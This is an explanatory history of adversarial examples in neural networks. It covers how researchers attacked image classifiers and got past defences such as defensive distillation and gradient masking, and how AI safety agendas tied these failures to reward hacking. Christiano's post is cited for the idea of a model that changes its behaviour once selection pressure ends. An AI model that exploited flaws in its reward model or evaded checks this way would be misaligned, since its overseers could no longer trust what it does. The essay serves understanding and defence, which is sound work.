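Most of these scenarios are accidents. Goodfellow conceded that adversarial examples are very unlikely to arise naturally, so the worry is stronger where someone gains from the error. Jason Yosinski, one of the researchers behind the fooling images, raised this concern in a Cornell University press release, *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (Steele, 2015). He said the work mattered because it had security implications and because it gave researchers a debugging tool for finding out what a network had actually learned. He suggested that malicious web pages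 could use such images to get past "safe search" filters, or that a face recognition system might accept an abstract pattern as an authorised visitor. Fred Schneider, a computer security expert at Cornell, pointed out that an intelligence agency might use a deep network to decide whether some activity was suspicious.

### Do networks see as people do?

The fooling images brought a second wave of press, mostly about how machines do not see as people do. Slashdot's *Research Highlights How AI Sees* (December 2014) asks whether they do and answers "Nope". *Wired* ran a similar story, which Slate reprinted in January 2015 as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures*.

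Jeff Clune discussed the images at a large machine learning conference in Montreal in December 2014. According to the *Wired* story, older and more experienced researchers there mostly found the results understandable, even if they wouldn't have predicted them. Newer researchers were struck that such powerful systems could be so plainly wrong. Clune took this as a sign of a generational change, because the people working with AI a few years earlier had built it themselves, but many now used ready-made networks. This is one participant's impression of a few days' conversation, but Goodfellow made a related point in 2015, saying that until recently nearly any input could fool an object recognition model, and researchers were surprised when a model worked.

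Berreby's feature in Nautilus treated the theme more carefully. Berreby wrote that people also see things that aren't there, such as a face in a piece of toast, but other people can understand the mistake because they share the same visual system. Nobody could similarly explain why a network classified television static as a cheetah. Berreby concluded that if people don't know why a machine did something strange, they can't make sure it won't happen again.

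Researchers had similar doubts. In December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as a fake elsewhere. Shalizi had told his reading group a month earlier that the features people perceive must be very different from those a network uses. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, he also speculates, under the heading "be careful what you wish for", that the network is doing exactly what its designers asked of it. Training rewards a network for being right on a finite set of images, but even ten million images leave large gaps in a space with 150,000 dimensions, and the training objective doesn't specify what should happen there.

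David Choi, an audience member, wondered whether the effect was just a feature of high-dimensional spaces, where most points in a region lie close to its boundary. Shalizi was not persuaded by the explanation in Szegedy's paper that each layer might magnify small changes, because the calculated limits apply to the whole network and not to the neighbourhood of a particular image. He also doubted that training on adversarial examples removed them, and thought it might only move them elsewhere.

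He suggested a psychological experiment to find out what adversarial examples for people would look like. Goodfellow thought the matter was largely settled. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so if human brains made the same kind of mistakes, these images would work on people as optical illusions, and they don't. That is good evidence that people don't share the networks' errors. People may still have errors of their own that nobody can search for, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain.

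### Was it a flaw in deep learning?

By early 2015 some researchers thought the press had gone too far. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, replied to the coverage in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, published on KDnuggets. He thought Szegedy's paper was well conceived and its claims "modest but insightful", and that the results were shocking only to people who expected a network to think like a human being.

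Lipton gave two reasons for calm. First, an attacker needs access to the model. A spammer can send messages and see which ones get through, but is unlikely ever to obtain Google's filter and optimise against it. Second, nearly all machine learning methods are open to attack. In a logistic regression, a linear classifier, with thousands of input features, an attacker can push just one feature to an extreme value. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, changing one answer may be enough. Lipton admitted that images differ in one respect, because pixel values can't leave a fixed range. He found the fooling images even less surprising, because recognisable pictures are a minuscule part of all possible pictures, so a search for an unrecognisable one has almost the whole space to work in.

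Lipton's article started a discussion in its comments with Yoshua Bengio and Goodfellow, and the site's editor asked Goodfellow to expand his side into the list of myths. Goodfellow had the stronger argument about access to the model, because an attacker can work from a substitute model, as Biggio's group had shown in 2013. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, pointed to the other method in a March 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. An attacker could estimate the gradient from the model's scores. His example of a threat was someone uploading an altered picture to get past a filter for "racy" images.

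The three largely agreed about the facts behind the second reason. Goodfellow had made adversarial examples for every kind of model he had tried, including nearest neighbour, which gives a new input the label of the most similar known example. Karpathy trained a plain linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. It had 12.3 million weights and was right only 3% of the time. He could make it give any label he chose by adding a small multiple of that label's weights to the picture. A version with a stronger penalty on large weights was harder to fool, but its accuracy fell to 1.6%. Karpathy acknowledged that fooling such a poor classifier is less impressive than fooling a good one. He wanted to show that the problem comes from the linear parts of deep networks, and he insisted that it was not a "flaw" in deep learning.

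But this argument shows only that the problem isn't specific to deep learning. If every classifier has adversarial examples, the problem is wider than the headlines suggested, and switching to another method doesn't avoid it. Goodfellow added that deep networks with adversarial training were the most resistant models he had studied. Karpathy also thought a solution was most likely to come from deep learning, though he knew of no good candidate. Goodfellow rejected the idea of detecting adversarial inputs and refusing to process them, because a spammer would still benefit from messages that the filter couldn't classify. He also thought machines should read the altered images correctly, since people do.

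### Did anyone mention advanced AI?

Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, does not come up under any name in the articles and posts by Bi, Durusau, Lipton, Goodfellow and Karpathy, Shalizi's slides, the paper by Neocleous and Schizas, the Cornell release, or the features in Slate and Nautilus. Nobody in these sources warns about machines more capable than people, either. The highly rated Slashdot comments include a joke about computers as smart as humans, but the dangers commenters discuss are ordinary ones involving cars and medical software.

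The closest thing to such a worry is at the end of the *Wired* story that Slate reprinted. The story grants that people were still in control of what they were building, but predicts that systems which increasingly help to build themselves will become too complex for people to understand. It does not suggest that these systems might pursue the wrong goals.

In the 2015 Nautilus article, Solon Barocas, a researcher at Princeton, reminded Berreby of an automated essay grader that the Educational Testing Service had used. Les Perelman, a former writing professor at MIT, had submitted an essay of long words and well-formed sentences with no argument, and received a perfect score. Barocas offered this as another example of machines judging differently from people. The case looks more significant in hindsight, because AI safety researchers would now recognise it as a relative of reward hacking,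 which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

### The Test of Time award

ICLR gave its first Test of Time award in 2024, after its programme chairs had looked through the papers of 2013 and 2014 for lasting impact. The winner was a paper by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling on a method for training networks to generate data, and "Intriguing properties of neural networks" was the runner-up. ICLR (2024) wrote that as neural networks spread into real applications, it is important to know when and how they might "behave in undesirable ways". It credited the runner-up with drawing attention to neural networks' vulnerability to small, almost imperceptible changes in the input, and with having "helped spawn" research on adversarial attacks and defences. The citation does not mention alignment or AI safety, or claim that the paper was the first to fool a classifier.

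Nor does it mention the paper's other finding, about single units and directions. Lipton had called that one the main result in 2015.

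## When did AI safety researchers take the result up, and for what reasons?

AI safety researchers added adversarial examples to their main research agendas in 2016, more than two years after Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper. They gave four kinds of reason for caring about them. Attackers might use adversarial examples to do harm. Even without an attacker, the examples showed that an accurate system could fail badly and confidently, which mattered for preventing accidents. An AI system that learns by increasing its reward might find and exploit the same kind of error in the network that computes the reward. Adversarial examples also offered a small, measurable problem on which people could practise making systems behave as intended.

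### What the first agendas left out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its research agenda about a year after Szegedy's paper and does not mention adversarial examples. Most of the agenda is theory about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself.

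The passage closest to the topic is about teaching a system what people value. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write down a rule for human intentions, any more than for spotting cats in pictures. But a system can learn to spot cats from examples, so they thought one could perhaps learn human intentions the same way. They took image recognition as an encouraging precedent, although Szegedy's group had already shown how easily such classifiers fail.

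Some AI safety researchers expected that a system could learn the wrong rule from its training examples. Suppose the examples label happy people "good" and needlessly suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and a system that had learned this rule might build large numbers of smiling animatronic dolls. The researchers proposed a system that would notice where its training examples leave a question open and ask its operators.

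This resembles the problem of adversarial examples, since in both cases a system fits its training examples and fails on other inputs. But the training examples with the dolls allow two readings, whereas thousands of labelled photographs make it clear that a slightly noisy picture of a pig does not show an airliner. Asking the operators also works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty, which fooled networks usually fail to do.

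Soares and Fallenstein do not explain the omission, but their criteria for choosing topics suggest a reason. They wanted problems that were tractable, neglected, specific to alignment, and unsafe to leave to later AI systems. They left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial", mainly because an active community was already working on it. They also thought that a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. By that standard, a fault in image classifiers would have looked like a job for ordinary AI research.

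In January 2015 a conference on the future of AI led to an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, and to a list of research priorities. A version titled *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) carries the date 23 January. The fuller text is by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first came out in *AI Magazine* in 2015. They divide the work of making AI robust into four parts:

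- verification, or proving that a system has certain properties
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't behave badly anyway
- security, or preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties"
- control, or keeping people able to correct a system once it is running

Adversarial examples would fit the definition of security exactly. But the security section covers software bugs such as Heartbleed, cyberattacks between states, and how defenders might use machine learning to detect intrusions or analyse malware. It doesn't mention that an attacker might fool the learned detector, although Biggio's group had fooled a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013.

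Other parts of the text also come close. Under long-term validity, Russell and colleagues recommend studying how learned versions of human concepts would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", and remark that little work existed on this. They also expect very capable reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, to try to manipulate or take over the reward signal. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Nobody connected these points to the research on image classifiers, although at least one person thanked in the text, Dileep George, knew of it and had tried the "starfish" picture on his phone at around that time.

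In August 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker investigating risks from advanced AI, interviewed its science adviser Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. It asked him which kinds of computer security research were getting little investment but might matter once AI was much more advanced (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, 2015).

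Steinhardt talked mainly about formal verification. Computer scientists could prove simple facts about a program, such as that a number stays within a range, but they had no good way to state complicated requirements about the real world. He also worried that talented people were choosing machine learning over security, and that attackers would use AI themselves, for example to give each car in a hijacked self-driving fleet a different harmful instruction. The notes do not mention adversarial examples, but they are two pages long and the question was about neglected work that might take decades, so this is weak evidence about what he thought of the topic. Within a year he had co-written a paper that cites adversarial examples.

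### An adversary nobody has met

Paul Christiano, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, came to the idea of worst-case failure through learning theory. His post *Handling adversarial errors*, on the website Arbital, does not mention adversarial examples. It is undated, but it comes from his blog on AI control, which he had started by 2015. For some learning systems, one can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes they will make, but the proof doesn't show when the mistakes will happen. Christiano concluded that a safe design should survive a few mistakes even if they come at the worst possible moments, as if an enemy had chosen them.

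He illustrated the point with a scheme of his own. Suppose a person wants an AI to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd, and can't check the answer directly. The person also asks about the primes from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the AI if its three answers are consistent. The person then picks one of the halves at random and repeats the process until the only question left is whether one particular number is prime, which is easy to check.

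Suppose an AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is right about every other number. Its answers are all consistent with each other, but the final answer is wrong. The check catches the mistake only if the random halving ends at 1, which has a one in 8,000 chance. The AI's average accuracy is excellent, because it is right about 7,999 numbers out of 8,000, but its result is still worthless.

Christiano thought it would be easier to build systems that tolerate a small number of badly timed failures than to give up the kind of learning that works best in practice or to understand it far better than anyone did. Even if no adversary existed, he took a scheme's failure under such errors as a sign of an undiscovered flaw.

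He did describe two situations in which the errors might really be badly timed, and called both outlandish. In one, training selects a model that performs well because that is how it survives, and the model changes its behaviour when the selection pressure ends. In the other, a system suspects that its world is a simulation that will soon stop. Neither situation is much like an image classifier misreading a noisy photograph. But the post contains the distinction between average and worst case that later gave safety researchers a use for research on adversarial examples.

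Christiano made the connection himself in a May 2016 blog post called "Red teams". A red team in this sense searches for situations in which a system would fail catastrophically, so that its builders can train it not to. The post's section on adversarial examples describes hardening systems against them as a possible prerequisite for red teaming. Adversarial examples would worry someone who hoped to rely on red teaming, because if training on known failures can't remove errors on images almost identical to ordinary photographs, it probably won't remove rarer and stranger errors either.

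Christiano was worried about accidents. The red team works for the builders, and the system can fail without anyone wanting it to. This made adversarial examples relevant even to people who didn't expect deliberate attacks, such as someone putting stickers on road signs.

### The agent as the attacker

A month later, in June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano and Steinhardt, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that were ready for experiments. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They thought one could discuss accidents without speculating about superintelligence, and used a fictional cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, cheat on the measure of its success, cut corners that its owner can't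 check often enough, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking, their term for a system cheating to earn its reward. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up mess may make more of it. One of the several sources of reward hacking they listed, "abstract rewards", involves neural networks. If a designer wants to reward something that is hard to define, such as a tidy office, a network will probably have to learn the concept from examples. Citing the 2013 and 2014 papers, they noted that such networks can be vulnerable to what they called adversarial counterexamples.

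The reasoning is easier to follow if the two searches stand side by side. An attacker looks for an image x that gets the highest possible score for a chosen label from a classifier, f. An agent looks for a way of behaving, π (pi), that leads to situations, s, with the highest possible average score from a reward network, r:

attacker: max over x of f(x)

agent: max over π of E[ r(s) ], where s is a situation that π leads to.

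The attacker and the agent both search for inputs that raise a network's output. The attacker knows the label is wrong and wants it to be. The agent isn't trying to cause an error, but it has access only to the score, not to what the designer meant. If a tidy office scores 0.9 and some strange arrangement of furniture and light scores 0.99 because of an error in the network, training will favour the strange arrangement.

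Amodei and colleagues added that a learned reward function with many inputs may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". Even a network that is right almost everywhere can be hacked, because a search for the highest score has to find only one place where the network's score is too high. Having many inputs makes such an error more likely, for the same reason as in the panda classifier.

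"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several remedies. One was to use image researchers' defences against adversarial examples, such as adversarial training. Another was to replace the fixed reward function with an opponent that looks for situations the agent claims are good but a person would rate as bad. The opponent would have to be, in some sense, more powerful than the agent. A third was to combine several reward functions by averaging them or taking the lowest, though the paper warned that some bad behaviour might fool all of them at once. Evidence from 2014 supports the warning, at least for averages, since Goodfellow's group of twelve digit-recognition networks was about as easy to fool as a single network.

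They also considered training the reward function in advance and then freezing it so that the agent can't influence it, but noted that further training then can't correct the function's mistakes. The function also stays the same while the agent searches it for errors to exploit.

Adversarial counterexamples take up only about half a dozen sentences in these passages, and Amodei and colleagues called them "just one manifestation of reward hacking", so a cure would solve only part of the problem. Their own examples support this. When the robot closes its eyes, its vision system correctly detects no mess, so a perfectly robust network would not fix the failure, which happens because the designer rewarded the wrong thing.

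Two other parts of the paper leave out adversarial examples, although a reader today might look for them there. The section on new environments discusses systems that are confidently wrong when the data change, such as a speech recogniser that has only heard clean recordings, but it doesn't mention images that someone has altered on purpose. Near the end, Amodei and colleagues list security among several related fields, with privacy and fairness, and give the example of a criminal who tries to fool a face recognition system. They treated an agent that finds a flaw in its reward function as part of their subject, but left a criminal who finds a flaw in a classifier to another research community. The people they thank for discussions include Goodfellow and Zaremba, who had both worked on Szegedy's paper.

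### The best possible screwdriver

Amodei and colleagues remarked that MIRI had worked at "a more philosophical level" and hadn't focused much on modern machine learning. This was a fair description of MIRI's 2014 agenda and may partly explain why it doesn't discuss image classifiers. But later in 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, which is about machine learning and makes more use of adversarial examples than "Concrete Problems" does.

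The main passage concerns what Taylor and colleagues called conservative concepts. Suppose a system has to make screwdrivers and learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other things. The obvious method is to train a classifier and have the system produce whatever the classifier rates most likely to be a screwdriver. The result may be extremely small, since tiny screwdrivers are cheap and easy to make, or odd in some way no one thought of. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's explanation that a system optimising a goal that depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

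They cited the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues as evidence that classifiers have this weakness. A classifier learns its decision boundary from the negative examples in its training data, and these need to resemble the negative examples it will encounter later. Searching for the input with the highest score then leads to unusual objects that the training data barely covered. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects doesn't show how it will classify them.

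Taylor and colleagues did not think adversarial training had solved this problem. A network trained on many adversarial examples still had others, and people would have to supply correct labels for "weird" objects, which they might find hard to judge. Labeling is hardly an obstacle in the classic experiments, because a picture of a pig that has changed by eight brightness steps is still a picture of a pig and keeps its label. A search that may produce any object has no original image whose label can be reused. The case Taylor and colleagues describe is closer to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, whose search could start from static and had no limit on how much it could change the image.

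Taylor and colleagues also considered adding a second network that tries to tell the system's screwdrivers from real ones, so that the system learns to make convincing ones. But a system may be able to see differences that it can't reproduce, for instance if it doesn't have exactly the right shade of paint. Another option was to reduce the examples to a few important features and make new objects that match on those. The network that picks out the features might then have adversarial examples itself, meaning weird objects that it declares a match. The researchers weren't sure that "conservative concept" was a well-defined idea.

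Taylor and colleagues also brought up adversarial examples when discussing systems that ought to ask for help. Neural networks are "notoriously overconfident", they wrote, citing Goodfellow and Nguyen, so a network won't notice when it should ask. They illustrated this with an old parable about a network that the US army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but which had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. If the Soviets found out about the network, they might disguise their tanks, much as spammers reword their messages. Taylor and colleagues described research on such attackers as relevant, but expected that applying it would take some effort.

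These researchers wanted guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that is right 95% of the time was no use to them. They also rejected any safety method that works only as long as the system does not discover some fact or strategy.

If nobody can make the concept robust, a designer could weaken the search instead. In 2015, Taylor had proposed that an agent pick at random from, say, the best 1% of actions instead of taking the one with the best predicted result. Suppose some way of choosing actions at random causes little harm on average. Restricting the choice to the best 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before, so the average harm is at most 100 times as great. This holds whatever the unknown harms are, even if an adversary chose them. The difficulty, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledged, is finding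 a way of choosing for which a random action is safe and an action in the best 1% still does the job.

### A small problem to practise on

By early 2017 researchers were also recommending adversarial examples as a subject for people who wanted to work on safety. On 24 February 2017 the AI company OpenAI published *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, with Goodfellow as first author and the security researcher Nicolas Papernot among the others. The article called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that people could work on in the short term and that was difficult enough to need serious research.

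The post argued that adversarial examples give "some traction on AI safety". People usually associate AI safety with very hard questions, it said, such as how to make systems much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. Nobody could experiment on such systems. But even simple existing algorithms already behave in ways their designers don't intend, and researchers could study those at once. The post pointed readers to cleverhans, a free software library for attacking one's own models, and invited them to join OpenAI.

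Adversarial examples were a sensible way to recruit researchers to AI safety. Anyone could make one with an ordinary network, measure how often the attack worked, and test whether a defence helped. Few other problems in AI safety had a quantitative measure in 2017.

The post's argument is weaker when applied to advanced AI. It shows that today's systems and future ones may share a general problem, a gap between what designers want and what they get. It doesn't show that the gaps have the same cause, or that closing one would help close the other. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon has failed at its task, but people who worry about very capable systems mostly expect them to succeed at the wrong task. The argument about reward functions connects the two problems most directly, but the post doesn't use it.

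Most of the dangers the post describes come from attackers, and its definition of adversarial examples mentions an attacker who designs them. For example, someone might use paint or stickers to make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a "yield" sign. Experiments on game-playing agents had shown that small changes to the screen could make an agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have gone up, or make it worse at spotting enemies in Seaquest. These agents were trained by reinforcement learning, so the weakness was not confined to image classifiers. But in these experiments someone else, not the agent, searched for the changes that caused the mistakes.

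### Should robustness come first?

In December 2017, Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, brought the reward argument and the image research together in a talk at a workshop on aligned AI at NIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. His main takeaway in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017) was that anyone who wants to guarantee safety through alignment will "probably need to solve the adversarial robustness problem first".

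Goodfellow reached this conclusion by defining alignment broadly, as learning and respecting human preferences. By that definition, people had been working on alignment for decades. Recognising objects means learning how people prefer to sort images, and judging whether a review is positive means learning how they prefer to sort sentences. Researchers were also beginning to teach reinforcement learning systems from human judgements, for example by training a simulated figure to do a backflip. Goodfellow thought this made reinforcement learning more like ordinary classification, and he asked whether it made reinforcement learning robust.

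Goodfellow explained his doubt in the next slides. On one of them, he described an adversarial image as the result of maximising a model's estimate of how much people would want to call it an "airplane". On this description, an attack on a classifier is an attempt to satisfy a learned model of human preferences as fully as possible. He concluded that maximising a reward puts the learned parts of a system "under exactly the same situation as adversarial attack". If those parts fail under attack, even a good safety plan that depends on them will fail.

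Goodfellow also considered two ways around the problem. One was for a system to avoid maximising anything and only produce things similar to those people had approved of before. He thought this should be easier, but the best image generators of 2017 still made strange images of spaniels, palaces and pizzas. One had learned from captioned pictures to add floating symbols to its images of cats. He considered these results better than the adversarial panda but still not good enough for safety.

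The other workaround was to have a system hold back when its confidence is low, and several proposals for aligned behaviour relied on this idea. But models are often more confident when they misclassify adversarial examples than when they classify ordinary images correctly. A system that defers to people only when it is unsure would therefore act on these errors without asking. Soares and Fallenstein's hope that a system would notice ambiguity and ask has the same weakness if the system relies on a neural network to detect the ambiguity.

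He gave the "if" in his claim its own slide because he didn't want to imply that alignment was the only or the best route to safety. People have different values, some have bad values, and human preferences are hard to model correctly. Other approaches could limit how much a system affects the world or make sure that its actions can be undone. People also manage to live and work together without agreeing on everything. He thought imperfect alignment could still make products more useful, and said only that the methods of the time weren't reliable enough to guarantee safety.

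The word "exactly" is the weakest step in the argument, because a white-box attacker can adjust every pixel by following the gradient, while a robot can reach only situations that its actions can bring about, and people may correct the reward model along the way. Goodfellow also allowed for a difference in his plans for future work. He wrote that adversarial examples within a max-norm limit "are not the real problem", and that for alignment the question should be about the inputs a system will visit while it tries to raise its reward. Later researchers tested how far ordinary training behaves like an attack.

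This is in tension with the second half of the talk, where Goodfellow reported progress on the older question. He presented two new defences for image classifiers, with results given as success rates on standard image collections. He admitted that there was "a long road ahead" and cited work suggesting that sufficiently accurate models might not be feasible. Even if the defences had worked perfectly on small changes to photographs, they would not have covered the screwdriver that MIRI worried about, because that object is not a slightly altered version of anything.

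At the same conference, Goodfellow also spoke at a workshop on machine learning and security. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017), the slides for that talk, opens with the same timeline, from Dalvi's spam filter through Biggio and Szegedy to the fast gradient sign method, and then covers attacks that rely on transfer. The two talks presented the same research, but the security talk was about outsiders who want a system to fail, while the other was about systems whose own training leads them to fail.

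### What each reason asks for

The record from 2014 to 2017 looks like this:

| Date | Text | Where adversarial examples appear | Main reason for including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Nowhere | None |
| January 2015 | Russell and colleagues | Nowhere | None |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Nowhere | None |
| May 2016 | Christiano, "Red teams" | A section of their own | Accidents |
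| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Under reward hacking | Exploitable reward functions |
| Later in 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | Mainly under conservative concepts | Exploitable reward functions, with accidents as a lesser theme |
| February 2017 | OpenAI | Throughout | Practice problem and attackers |
| December 2017 | Goodfellow | Throughout | Exploitable reward functions |

The reasons are independent enough that a person could accept one and reject the others, and each calls for a different kind of success.

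Someone worried about attackers needs to make attacks more trouble than they are worth. Secrecy, query limits, and human review of suspicious cases can help, even if the network stays fragile. As with malware, how much the attacker changes the input matters little.

Adversarial examples rarely arise by chance, as Goodfellow had conceded. The argument that they matter for accidents must therefore also assume either that the system will run so often that very rare failures will happen, or that a failure would be so bad that even a tiny chance of one is too much. Christiano and MIRI were thinking of systems for which at least one of these would be true, but a company that sorts holiday photographs has no reason to assume either.

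The argument from reward functions doesn't depend on chance or malice, because training itself searches for inputs that score highly, including ones the reward model scores wrongly. Zachary Lipton's objection that attackers rarely have access to the model doesn't apply either, because the agent receives the reward model's scores repeatedly during training, by design. Success here requires that the reward model be right about everything the agent can reach, or that people notice and correct its errors quickly enough, so robustness to small-norm perturbations is the wrong measure.

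Work on adversarial examples is useful practice if its lessons carry over to other problems, and failure can teach as much as success. If many capable people can't make a classifier reliable under tiny changes to photographs, that is some reason to doubt anyone who promises much broader reliability for a more powerful system.

None of these writers claimed that robust classifiers would be enough to make advanced AI safe, and by "first" Goodfellow implied that other alignment work would remain. Later surveys treated robustness and alignment as separate problems. One was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on "Concrete Problems", wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. A reward model that an agent can fool is both a robustness problem and an alignment problem, though.

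## Why were adversarial examples so hard to remove?

In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure neural networks "are within reach". Six months later Goodfellow told an audience of alignment researchers that there was "a long road ahead", and he was right. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences did not work. Many of these defences stopped the usual attacks from finding errors without removing the errors, a fault researchers call gradient masking.

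### Hiding the gradient

Defensive distillation was one proposed defense against adversarial examples. The designer trains a network, records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce them. During both rounds of training, the program divides the network's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. It skips this division once the second network is in use. The designers reported that this method cut the success rate of the best attack from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST digits, the rate was 91% with T = 1, 24% with T = 5 and 0.5% with T = 100.

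Suppose a network chooses between two labels and gives an image the scores 5 and 0. The probability of each label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over both labels, so the network is 99.3% sure of the first label. If that label is correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two scores is

p₁ − 1 = −0.0067 and p₂ = 0.0067.

These numbers are small, but backpropagation can carry them back to the pixels, and an attack mostly needs their direction.

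Now suppose the same network had learned with T = 100. To give the same probabilities during training, its scores must be about 100 times as large, here 500 and 0. In use, the scores are no longer divided by T, so the probability of the second label is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds p₂ to 0 and p₁ to 1. Both parts of the gradient are then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the image.

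The network's label depends only on which score is largest, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it. Any altered image that fools the network with small scores also fools it with large ones. An attacker can divide the scores by 100 to get the gradient back.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that three small changes to a standard attack were enough to defeat defensive distillation. The modified attack produced the wrong label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented stronger attacks for three norms, which succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. It also reported that the scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities had an average total size of 5.8 in an ordinary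 network and 482 in a distilled one.

Distillation helped somewhat. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average max-norm change an attack needed from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still below the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Carlini and Wagner also got around the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, continuing until it assigned the wrong label with high confidence, and found that the distilled network misclassified them too.

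Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, had reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and found that the method still failed after they divided the scores by T, though they could not explain why. The two sides agreed on this result but disagreed about how much a failed attack proves. Biggio's group had faced the same question in 2013, when small neural networks seemed hard to fool because their score was almost flat.

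### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on gradients that were hidden from an attacker or useless to one. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

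One way a defence can remove the gradient is to pass the image first through a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with the row of digits 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the slope is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real step but computed the gradient as though the step were a similar smooth function. If the step only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, its output is almost the same as its input, so the attacker can ignore the step when computing the gradient.

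Other defences add randomness. One resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border, so a gradient computed for one size and border is a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all combinations of size and border as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over many random choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

A third group of defenses runs the image through such a long computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of real images to replace the input with a similar but more probable image. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by approximating the long computation when they calculated the gradient.

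The table compares some of the results. Each figure is the percentage of images that the defended network classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Images | Designers' figure | Athalye and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Compression and other transformations of the image | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
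| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Adversarial training in stages, with a smaller budget | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 15 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 47 |

The two defences whose reported robustness held up were both forms of adversarial training, and neither hides the gradient. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, because the encoding weakened the attack used in training and the network never learned to resist a strong one.

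Athalye and colleagues also listed ways to check whether a defense's test results can be trusted. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, since the first can ignore the extra access. Allowing larger changes to the image should never make an attack less successful, and with no limit the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image. Random guessing shouldn't find errors that a gradient search misses. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably failing because of a flaw in the attack, not because the model is robust.

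### Testing with adaptive attacks

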